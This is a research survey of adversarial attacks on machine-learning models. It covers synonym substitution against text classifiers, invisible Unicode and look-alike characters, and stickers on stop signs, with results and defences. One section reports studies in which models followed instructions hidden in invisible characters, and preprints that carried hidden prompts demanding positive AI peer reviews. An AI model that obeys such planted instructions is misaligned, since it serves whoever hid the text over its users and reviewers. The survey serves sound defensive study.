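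Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent confident that a review is negative. If deleting "contrived" lowers its confidence to 60 per cent, the importance of "contrived" is 0.35. If deleting "characters" lowers it only to 94 per cent, the importance of "characters" is 0.01, and TextFooler will probably change the label before it reaches that word.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to a word it has already dealt with. Take a review with ten replaceable words and eight acceptable synonyms for each. Every word has nine options, including staying as it is, so the number of versions is

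9¹⁰ = 3,486,784,401,

or about 3.5 billion. The greedy search needs one query for the original, ten for the deletions and at most 80 for the substitutions, about 90 in all. It can miss two replacements that work only in combination, so its failure on a text does not prove that the text is safe.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The strongest model they attacked was BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They used a version with 110 million parameters and trained it further for each task.

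| Texts | Average length | BERT's accuracy before | After TextFooler | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News items, by topic | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real and fake news | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

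In a short film review, TextFooler replaced about three words out of 20. One review complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, switched its classification from negative to positive. Most readers would still take the review as negative.

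Which words the researchers replaced mattered a great deal. When they picked the same share of words at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68.3 per cent. The attacks also transferred poorly to two older networks, which still correctly classified 84 to 85 per cent of the long film reviews altered to fool BERT, compared with their usual accuracy of about 90 per cent.

### Whether readers accept the new wording

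In an encouraging first human check, Jin and colleagues asked two native English speakers to judge 100 film reviews altered to fool the LSTM. People gave the originals and the altered versions the same label 92 per cent of the time. The judges rated the pairs' similarity at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). Their grammar ratings fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. But Jin and colleagues also found clear mistakes in other texts, such as "testify the ransom money" in a sentence about a man showing the money.

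Morris and colleagues suspected that asking people whether two sentences were similar had been too easy a test, since people may say yes simply because the sentences share most of their words. The researchers therefore asked ten crowd workers per example how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original in half of the cases. Some replacements were plainly wrong, such as "baffling" for a "riveting" performance and "gargantuan character interaction" for "great character interaction".

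They also showed workers single film reviews, half of them altered, and asked which ones a computer had changed. Workers flagged 57 per cent of the altered reviews and 19 per cent of the originals. In one example listed by Tonni and colleagues, one of ten judges suspected the original review, which mentioned "paper thin supporting characters", but seven suspected the altered version, which had "paper lean favours qualities" instead.

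The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews and recruited 378 adults to judge the results. In the main part, each person saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same review. People gave the correct label to 71.9 per cent of the altered reviews and 88.8 per cent of the originals. Some reviews are hard to label even when unaltered, so the alterations probably account for only the 17-point gap, not all the errors. People thought a computer had altered 60.3 per cent of the altered reviews and 21.4 per cent of the originals.

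Both these figures and those of Morris and colleagues give a d′ of about 1.1, where d′ is the measure of detectability used earlier for photographs. By this measure, the altered reviews were about as easy to tell from unaltered ones as the photographs that M-Attack-V2 changed by up to 8 brightness levels, but the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

The results varied widely between attacks.

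| Attack | How it works | People gave the correct label | People judged it computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model proposes words | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
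| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |

People were less suspicious of reviews altered by BAE and CLARE than of those altered by most other attacks, but they labelled these reviews correctly only slightly more often than chance. Both attacks use a language model to suggest replacement words, which tend to read well but may reverse the review's verdict. Reviews altered by TextFooler usually kept their verdict but often sounded unnatural.

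The comparison was limited to reviews of at most 50 words, and longer texts might hide changes better. The researchers sampled evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40 per cent of the words, so heavily altered reviews may count for more than they would in an attack's normal output. FGA and IGA could change at most 20 per cent of the words, which probably helped them, since suspicion rose with the number of changes. Even so, people who knew how many words had changed could identify 52 per cent of the changed words.

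In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) judged replacements one at a time and came to a much harsher conclusion. For each of four attacks, crowd workers saw 100 text fragments with the changed word highlighted. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24 per cent of TextFooler's replacements and 3 per cent of BAE's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

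Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that make i of them, the share of valid attacks is approximately

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

If a single replacement preserves meaning 24 per cent of the time (q = 0.24), an attack with two replacements does so 5.8 per cent of the time and one with three 1.4 per cent. Using the actual numbers of replacements, the researchers estimated that about 4 per cent of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1 per cent of BAE's preserved meaning.

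The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, because readers probably become less tolerant as changes accumulate. But good replacements may cluster in the same texts. In the extreme case, a quarter of the attacks would contain only good replacements and the rest only bad ones, so a quarter would be valid even though the average replacement was no better.

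Only 4 per cent of TextFooler's attacks preserve meaning, yet people give the correct label to 86 per cent of its reviews. The figures differ partly because the two studies used different texts, but also because they applied different standards. In one of the reviews that Morris and colleagues printed, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens". That replacement would fail the test used by Hauser and colleagues, but it leaves the reviewer's opinion of the film unchanged. Many of TextFooler's reviews therefore expose errors by the classifier, even if few would pass as careful rewording.

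### Success rates under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues next measured how much of TextFooler's success depended on lenient rules. They raised the minimum similarity between the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9 and required a similarity of 0.98 between the sentences, measured with a different encoder. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error according to the grammar checker. They had asked people whether the meaning was the same and set the thresholds at the point where, on average, people agreed that it was.

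Across five datasets, the attack success rate against BERT fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent. On short film reviews, it fell from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent, while the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18. Workers asked to identify altered reviews were right 58.8 per cent of the time, down from 69.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. One attack that still succeeded changed only "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which switched BERT's classification of the review from negative to positive.

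Removing the rule about word similarity had the largest effect, raising the success rate on short film reviews from 10.6 to 52.9 per cent. Removing the sentence rule raised it to 28.7 per cent, and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6 per cent. The search method made little difference. A genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered versions and combines the best ones, succeeded on 12.0 per cent of the reviews but needed about 4,400 queries for each, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

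However, Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements whose similarity scores were too low to meet these strict thresholds. The 10.6 per cent figure may therefore understate how often an acceptable rewording can fool BERT.

Training on altered texts gave mixed results. After Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, the model's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. Morris and colleagues averaged over five training runs and found no significant gain.

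Hauser and colleagues did better with a method that needs less computation. During training, they replaced important words with random neighbours from the embedding space. When classifying a text, the system made eight copies with different random replacements and added up the model's scores. The new training cut TextFooler's success rate on news items from 85 to 52 per cent, and adding the copies cut it to 4 per cent. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point. They describe the use of copies as reversing attacks that had already succeeded. An attacker who planned for the random copies might succeed more often, as attackers did against several randomised defences for images.

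### Attackers who do not need to hide

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object to requiring that changes be unnoticeable. Someone who posts an abusive message wants it to get past the filter and still be understood, and cares little whether it looks altered. The researchers would therefore judge attacks first by whether they fool the filter, keep the harmful meaning and need few queries, and only then by how small and well written the changes are.

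They also think that researchers have chosen unrealistic test cases. Film reviews are not a security problem, and a real filter usually only accepts or rejects a message, without giving the confidence scores that TextFooler relies on. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on five security-related datasets, including spam and hate speech. TextFooler's success rate ranged from 0.2 to 23.9 per cent, and crude edits modelled on what ordinary users do succeeded more often on all five.

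Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni and colleagues add fake customer reviews and phishing emails, which have to get past both a filter and a wary reader. People found 60 per cent of the altered texts suspicious, which would be a serious problem for a phishing campaign. For an abusive comment, the more relevant figure is the 72 per cent of texts that kept their label.

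### Word substitution against large language models

The models attacked in these studies are small by current standards, but researchers still use the same attacks on newer models. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested TextFooler and a similar attack on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. On a task about political bias, GPT-2 Large's accuracy fell from about 68 to 38 per cent.

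*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) tested BAE on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the attacker could see the probability of each answer. The attack altered the questions and instructions but not the answer options. When targeted, Mistral-7B lost 12 points of accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 and Qwen2-7B lost 22. An attack that changed single characters lowered their accuracy by 8 to 15 points.

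Part of this loss may have occurred because BAE changed the meaning of some questions. BAE was one of the two attacks whose altered reviews people labelled at little better than chance, and models that the attack did not target also lost 5 to 9 points on the altered questions. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Qwen2-7B lost only 5 points under BAE in another experiment in the same paper.

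Larger models resist simple edits much better. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An existing method based on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrase succeeded at most about 1 per cent of the time on every dataset. When a language model rewrote each text in response to the detector's answers, the success rate on GPT-4o ranged from 47 to 97 per cent.

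Rewriting of this kind changes far more than a few words, which again raises the question of whether the new text keeps the original meaning. A language model, rather than a person, judged whether each new text was close enough to the original. When Llama-3-70B was the judge, a simpler version of the attack often received high similarity scores for much shorter texts that kept only fragments of the original. The experiment also did not include a guided synonym search like TextFooler's. It therefore shows that strong models withstand blind word replacement, but not whether they would withstand a search guided by their answers.

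*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that detect machine-written text. Their accuracy fell gradually as random synonyms replaced more of the words, and more sharply when the researchers paraphrased whole sentences.

Some defences come with a proof that no combination of listed synonyms can change the label, but so far these work mainly on small models. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) trains a network to limit both how steeply its output changes as the word embeddings move and how quickly that steepness changes. The method certified 90.7 per cent accuracy on a dataset of Yahoo texts, but its derivation covers LSTMs and convolutional networks, not the much larger transformer models behind today's chatbots. The proof also covers only the synonyms on the list. An attacker can still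 use a synonym the list omits, and if the list wrongly pairs "riveting" with "baffling", the certified classifier has to treat the two as interchangeable.

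## Text that looks the same but is encoded differently

Readers can see when an attacker replaces a word with a synonym. The attacker can instead change only the numbers that the computer uses to store the text. Readers can't perceive this change as long as the screen shows the same letters as before.

### From stored numbers to letters and tokens

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers called code points. Nearly all modern software uses Unicode, a standard that gives every character in the world's writing systems its own code point. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, puts the total at 143,859 characters from 154 scripts, plus emoji and many control characters, which affect the layout of text but have no visible shape. Characters from different alphabets have different code points even when they look alike. For example, most fonts draw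 the Latin "a" (code point 97) and the Cyrillic "a" (code point 1072) identically.

To display text, a program looks up the character for each code point, applies any control characters and draws a shape, or glyph, from a font. A language model receives numbers instead of glyphs. A program called a tokeniser divides the stored text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, and passes their numbers to the model. A typical tokeniser keeps a frequent word such as "father" whole and splits a rare word into several pieces. Some tokenisers replace anything they don't recognise with a single "unknown" token.

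If someone swaps a Latin "a" for a Cyrillic one, the word looks the same but no longer matches its usual token. The model then receives rare fragments or the "unknown" token. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Google Translate. The service correctly translated "paypal" from English into Russian as "PayPal", but with the Cyrillic "a" in place of the Latin one, it returned the Russian word for "father".

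Scammers used similar tricks long before researchers studied them. In July 2000, a fake PayPal site collected passwords at an address with a capital "I" in place of the final "l". *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put invisible characters into web links to get past Microsoft's email protection.

### Four kinds of encoding change

Boucher and colleagues studied four ways to change the stored text without changing its appearance:

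- *Invisible characters* take up no space on the screen. One of them in the middle of a word can make the tokeniser treat the word as two shorter ones.
- *Look-alikes*, or homoglyphs, are characters such as the Cyrillic "a" that have the same or nearly the same glyph as another character.
- *Reordering* uses the control characters that set the direction of text. Unicode needs them because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and may share a sentence with English. In one test, the screen showed a request to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits were in reverse order, and the French translation named account 4321.
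- *Deletion* adds extra letters followed by backspace characters. The display removes the letters, but the model still processes them. Copying text usually leaves deleted letters behind, so the attacker generally has to submit the stored text directly.

Whether a change is invisible depends on the software that displays it. Boucher and colleagues decided which characters counted as invisible by checking a widely available font, not by testing readers. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) checked 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, and these may still show up in some browsers or text editors.

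Replacing letters with accented or similar-looking ones is plainly visible but preserves the meaning of a text. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) made these replacements and asked six people to type out the original sentences. With 80 per cent of the characters replaced, people still recovered at least 93 per cent of the characters on average. Attacks of this kind lowered the performance of language-processing models by up to 82 per cent.

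For encoding changes, the budget is the number of insertions or replacements. A larger budget makes a perturbation easier to see in a photograph, but a sentence with 50 invisible characters looks the same as a sentence with one. Boucher therefore calls the budget effectively "free". Software can still count the characters, so it may easily detect a large number of them.

### Results with one and three changes

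To disrupt a translation, Boucher and colleagues used a black-box search for

δ with at most b changes that maximises distance(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where f(x) is the translation of the original sentence. The distance is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one translation into the other, so "cat" and "cart" are 1 apart. The search starts with 32 random versions of the sentence. In each of up to ten rounds, it combines existing versions into new ones and keeps those that have more effect. This takes roughly 350 queries per sentence.

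The sentence "And I think about my father." has 28 characters, including the full stop. With three kinds of invisible character, there are 87 ways to insert one and about 121,000 ways to insert three. The search tries only a small part of these, but the attack can work without finding the best one. Boucher found that when he made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt usually worked, particularly against classifiers.

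The table shows the results of running this sentence through an English-to-French translation model from Facebook. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invisible characters | BLEU | Rough meaning of the French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it is the end of the run for my father |
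| 2 | 12.4 | And I think worry about my body fat worries him |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's |

The errors show how invisible characters split the words. One split "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end". In the next version, another split "father" into "fat" and "her".

Boucher and colleagues found the same pattern beyond this single sentence. They tested five open models and three commercial services on five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names and recognising emotions. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. One change of any kind significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three changes made most of them useless.

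With five changes, the attack made the sentence-comparison model output a chosen label 80.0 per cent of the time, or 79.6 per cent if the attacker saw only the final label and no confidence scores. The correct label was one of the three targets, so about 33 per cent of cases would have counted as successes without an attack. The success rate for finding names reached 90.2 per cent, but an attack counted as successful if just one output token had the target label.

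The tests of commercial systems used only 20 sentences each for the Google and Microsoft translation services and 50 comments for Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. Sentences altered to disrupt one translation service also disrupted the other, even though the search for alterations had used only the first. *Boosting Big Brother*, a later paper by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, showed that encoding changes could also manipulate the results of Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

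Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight systems, the ones that handled toxic comments, names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenisers probably ignore such characters, although the training data may also have contained them.

Changing more characters does not always help the attacker. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced letters in machine-written text with look-alikes and tested whether a detector still recognised the text as machine-written. The detector missed 13 per cent of the texts when 5 per cent of the characters had changed, and 41 per cent when either 20 or 30 per cent had changed.

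### Spam filters on real phones

A change to the encoding is useful in practice only if it reaches its target intact. In September 2026, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text messages. The researchers sent ten messages with each kind of change to an Android phone and an iPhone, over ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact and displayed correctly on both phones. Reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the control character while the message was being written. The test used one sending phone and one SIM card in one country, so other networks may treat these characters differently.

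The researchers then tested three phone apps that filter spam by its content. The table shows the share of spam messages each app caught. For comparison, it includes results for messages with visible extra spaces inside typical spam words.

| App | Unaltered | Visible spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
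| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

The encoding changes got more spam past every app, but the visible spaces worked almost as well. The main advantage of an invisible change for a spammer may therefore be that the recipient sees a normal message.

Salman and colleagues also trained their own filter, based on BERT. It caught 99.0 per cent of unaltered spam and 94.9 per cent of spam with invisible characters, but only 41.3 per cent of spam with look-alikes. After they added examples of all nine attacks in the study to its training data, it caught 99.5 per cent of spam with look-alikes.

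A real filter will face attacks that its designers did not expect, so the researchers trained another version on only two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. This version caught 79.7 per cent of spam with look-alike characters, which were not in its training data. That is nearly twice the original figure, but 19.8 percentage points below the filter trained on every attack. On five other unseen attacks, which altered visible letters, spaces or words, the gap was at most 2.3 points.

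Salman and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adversarial training carries over almost completely within a family of attacks but less well to a different family. The evidence for transfer within a family is weaker than it looks, because the original filter already caught 94 to 97 per cent of spam altered by those five attacks, which left little room for improvement. The result for look-alikes is more informative because the original filter did badly on them.

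Combining three different filters, so that a message counted as spam if any one of them flagged it, raised the share of spam with look-alikes that was caught to 88.6 per cent, still without training on look-alikes. But the combination wrongly flagged 2.94 per cent of legitimate messages, compared with 0.82 per cent for the single filter trained on every attack. If 50 of every 1,000 messages were spam, the single filter would flag about 49 spam messages and 8 legitimate ones, while the combination would flag about 50 and 28. More than a third of the messages the combination blocked would then be legitimate, and some of them might be bank alerts or login codes.

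### Large language models and hidden instructions

Large language models often recover the intended text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many models still performed well when invisible characters outnumbered visible ones several times over. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alike characters, but that most of the models could not identify one readable version of the digit 7.

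A different risk is that a model able to decode invisible characters might also follow instructions written in them. In March 2026, *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic with 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The tests used two ways of encoding the hidden text, varied how much the models were told about the code, from nothing to a full explanation, and compared results with and without a tool for running Python. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, across 8,308 graded outputs that included some ordinary questions as a control.

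| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

With the tool, a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising them directly. The results also depended on which of two codes was used to hide the text. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in one code, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none in that code but about 70 per cent in the other.

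These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page or email. In three of the four conditions, the prompt told the model that hidden text was present, and someone who controls only a document usually cannot add such a hint. When the prompt gave no hint, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1 per cent of the time without the tool and at most 11 per cent with it. Graves therefore treats the results with hints mainly as a measure of whether models can decode such text, not of how often they do so unprompted.

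Some people hide instructions written in ordinary letters by making the text white on a white page or too small to read. The code points are normal, and software that extracts the text from the file passes it to the model. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 research preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, and the others contained requests for acceptance or lists of strengths to praise.

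It is less clear whether these instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that asked for a positive review with no negative points. The model mentioned negative points anyway, and would have rated the paper very highly even without the instruction. However, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the research, cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses reported. It also cites studies in which rewording the visible text without changing its meaning raised scores.

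### Defences and their costs

The most general defence is to give the model the text that a person would see. Boucher and colleagues turned each altered sentence into an image, read it with optical character recognition (OCR), and gave the result to the translation model. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. The defence requires no retraining, but it adds computation to every input, and OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text, which lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2 per cent. The same approach should remove white text on a white page, because none of it appears in the image.

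Another option, which needs less computation, is to clean the stored text before it reaches the tokeniser. Unicode defines standard normalisation forms that merge different encodings of the same character. For example, "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and normalisation makes the two identical. It does not merge the Latin and Cyrillic "a", because they are different letters. Catching look-alikes requires an additional table that maps each one to its common counterpart. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of confusable characters, but Boucher and colleagues consider a complete mapping a daunting task. Applying such a table to every text would also damage real Russian by turning some of its letters into Latin ones.

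Removing all invisible characters blocks the attacks that use them, but some languages need these characters. Graves notes that Indic scripts, such as the one used for Hindi, use an invisible joiner to control how neighbouring letters combine. Persian uses an invisible separator inside many ordinary words. Some emoji are several symbols linked by joiners, so removing the joiners may split a family emoji into separate people. A filter that is harmless in English can therefore introduce spelling errors in other languages, and a model may then perform worse for their speakers. Graves recommends targeting the specific patterns that hidden messages use instead of whole categories of characters.

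Direction controls raise a similar problem for Hebrew and Arabic. Boucher and colleagues suggest applying Unicode's display rules first, so that the model receives the letters in the order they appear on screen. This undoes the attack and keeps mixed-language text readable. Backspace characters are easier to handle, since they have few legitimate uses in finished text and a system can carry out the deletions or show a warning.

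## Stickers on traffic signs

The attacks described so far alter a file, so the model receives exactly the numbers the attacker chose. Someone who alters a road sign has much less control, because the model works from pictures that the car's camera takes, each from a slightly different place. The perturbation has to survive printing, the weather and the camera, and drivers can look at it too.

### What distance and printing do to a pattern

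For a sign that faces the camera, simple geometry gives its width in the picture:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width of the sign / distance.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 75-centimetre sign spans 75 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres, so each pixel covers 1 centimetre of the sign at 10 metres and 3 centimetres at 30. If the sign carries alternating dark and light stripes, each 1 centimetre wide, every stripe can fill its own column of pixels at 10 metres. At 20 metres, each pixel averages one dark and one light stripe, and the pattern turns plain grey. At 30 metres, each pixel averages three stripes, which leaves at most a third of the original contrast. An attack that depends on such fine detail may work at one distance and fail at another.

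The viewing angle matters as well, since a sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour goes from 30 metres away from the sign to 10 metres away in about 1.4 seconds. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 43 pictures, each at a different scale.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists further constraints. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. A camera may not register very small changes in brightness, which limits how faint a perturbation can be. The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees or buildings behind it. Restricting changes to a few brightness levels, as is usual for photographs, is therefore of little use for signs.

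### The claim that moving cameras defeat the attacks

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that these changes protect a moving car. They used three standard methods to compute perturbations for photographs of stop signs, with budgets of up to 51 levels. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres for a full-sized sign. The table shows how often YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, detected the printed signs.

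| Printed sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres, but none lowered it noticeably at 1.5 metres. The second result is weak evidence that distance protects the detector, because YOLO missed 72 per cent of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for the attacks to prevent. Perturbations computed for a sign classifier instead of YOLO had a coarser pattern, and one kind still worked at the greater distance. It cut YOLO's detection rate from 67 to 47 per cent at 0.5 metres and from 30 to 7 per cent at 1.5 metres.

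Lu and colleagues also fixed printed, altered signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It called one a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The researchers reasoned that a car could ignore occasional errors by taking a majority vote over many frames. But they had tested only perturbations computed for a single view, and they left open whether a perturbation could work from most distances and angles.

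### Optimising over many views

About a week later, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post published by OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. In his example, a classifier labelled a picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. In a picture 300 pixels wide, this moves the edges by only about a third of a pixel. He then made images that kept the wrong label under random changes of scale, rotation and position.

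Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they call expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

E[ L(T(x + δ), t) ] + λ × E[ d(T(x + δ), T(x)) ].

T is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen range, such as a rotation followed by a change in brightness, and T(x + δ) is the image the classifier receives. E is the expectation, or average, over these transformations. The first term is the average loss for the target label t, so it is low when the classifier gives that label in most views. The second term is the average visible difference d between the altered and unaltered objects, and λ sets the weight of this term.

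Suppose four views are equally likely. One perturbation gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in the first view and 0.01 in the other three. Another gives it 0.6 in all four. Optimising for the first view alone would produce the first perturbation, because its loss in that view is 0.01, compared with 0.51 for the second. Averaged over all four views, the first perturbation's loss is about 3.46 and the second's is still 0.51, so the second is better under the new objective.

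Computing the average over every possible view is impossible, so at each step the algorithm samples some transformations, computes the gradient through each one and follows the average gradient. A transformation can also be the whole process of rendering a 3D object from a given angle, which lets the attacker optimise the object's surface colours.

Athalye and colleagues first tested flat images in simulation, applying 1,000 random transformations to each of 1,000 images. The classifier gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. For a baseball designed to be classified as espresso, the corresponding figures were 59, 31 and 10.

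These results show that a change of viewpoint does not necessarily undo an attack. However, withstanding a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Some of the altered images looked the same as the originals, but others had visible changes. The method is not guaranteed to work for views outside the chosen range, and these were white-box attacks on a classifier of everyday objects, not on a car.

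### The stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues applied a similar idea to road signs. They averaged the loss over photographs of real signs taken from different positions, along with artificial changes in cropping and brightness, since simulation alone may miss some physical effects. Their objective has three parts:

average loss for the target label + λ × size of the perturbation + printing penalty.

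For each colour in the perturbation, the printing penalty adds the product of that colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so a colour the printer can match exactly adds nothing. A mask confines the changes to chosen areas of the sign.

The researchers built two classifiers. One distinguished 17 kinds of American sign and was 91 per cent accurate on its test set. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, was 95.7 per cent accurate. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by tests, a phone in a car filmed the approach from about 76 metres at up to 32 kilometres an hour, and the classifier received every tenth frame. They counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong label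 and had recognised the unaltered sign under the same conditions.

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
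| Poster covering a right-turn sign | American | Stop | 73.3% | – |

There were only 15 stationary photographs, so each accounts for nearly 7 percentage points of the success rate. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. In one photograph of the abstract stickers, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37 per cent and "stop" 31 per cent.

Any driver who looks at the sign can see the stickers, which are black and white shapes on a red sign, so they are inconspicuous at best. Eykholt and colleagues made the stickers resemble graffiti because people are used to vandalised signs and pay them little attention, so the perturbation can "hide in the human psyche". That is plausible, but they did not ask drivers whether the stickers looked suspicious. People can still read the word "STOP", so the sign keeps its meaning.

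### Finding the sign before reading it

A limitation of the study soon revived the dispute. The researchers cropped the pictures to the sign by hand before giving them to the classifiers, whereas a car has to find the sign in a wide view of the road. A program that both finds and classifies signs is called a detector.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the stop-sign study. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that careful cropping and resizing remove most of the effects of distance and angle, which an attack on a car has to overcome.

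A detector draws a box around each object, and the box is rarely exact. Researchers score it by dividing the area that the drawn box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. If a box of the right size is off to one side by a third of the sign's width, the score is

(2/3) / (4/3) = 0.5,

which the usual standard still counts as correct. A perturbation aimed at a detector must therefore work wherever the sign happens to lie in the box. Eykholt and colleagues had seen some effect of this themselves. When they cropped the pictures at random, the abstract stickers produced the target label 70 per cent of the time on the American classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. They caused some error in 90 and 100 per cent of cases.

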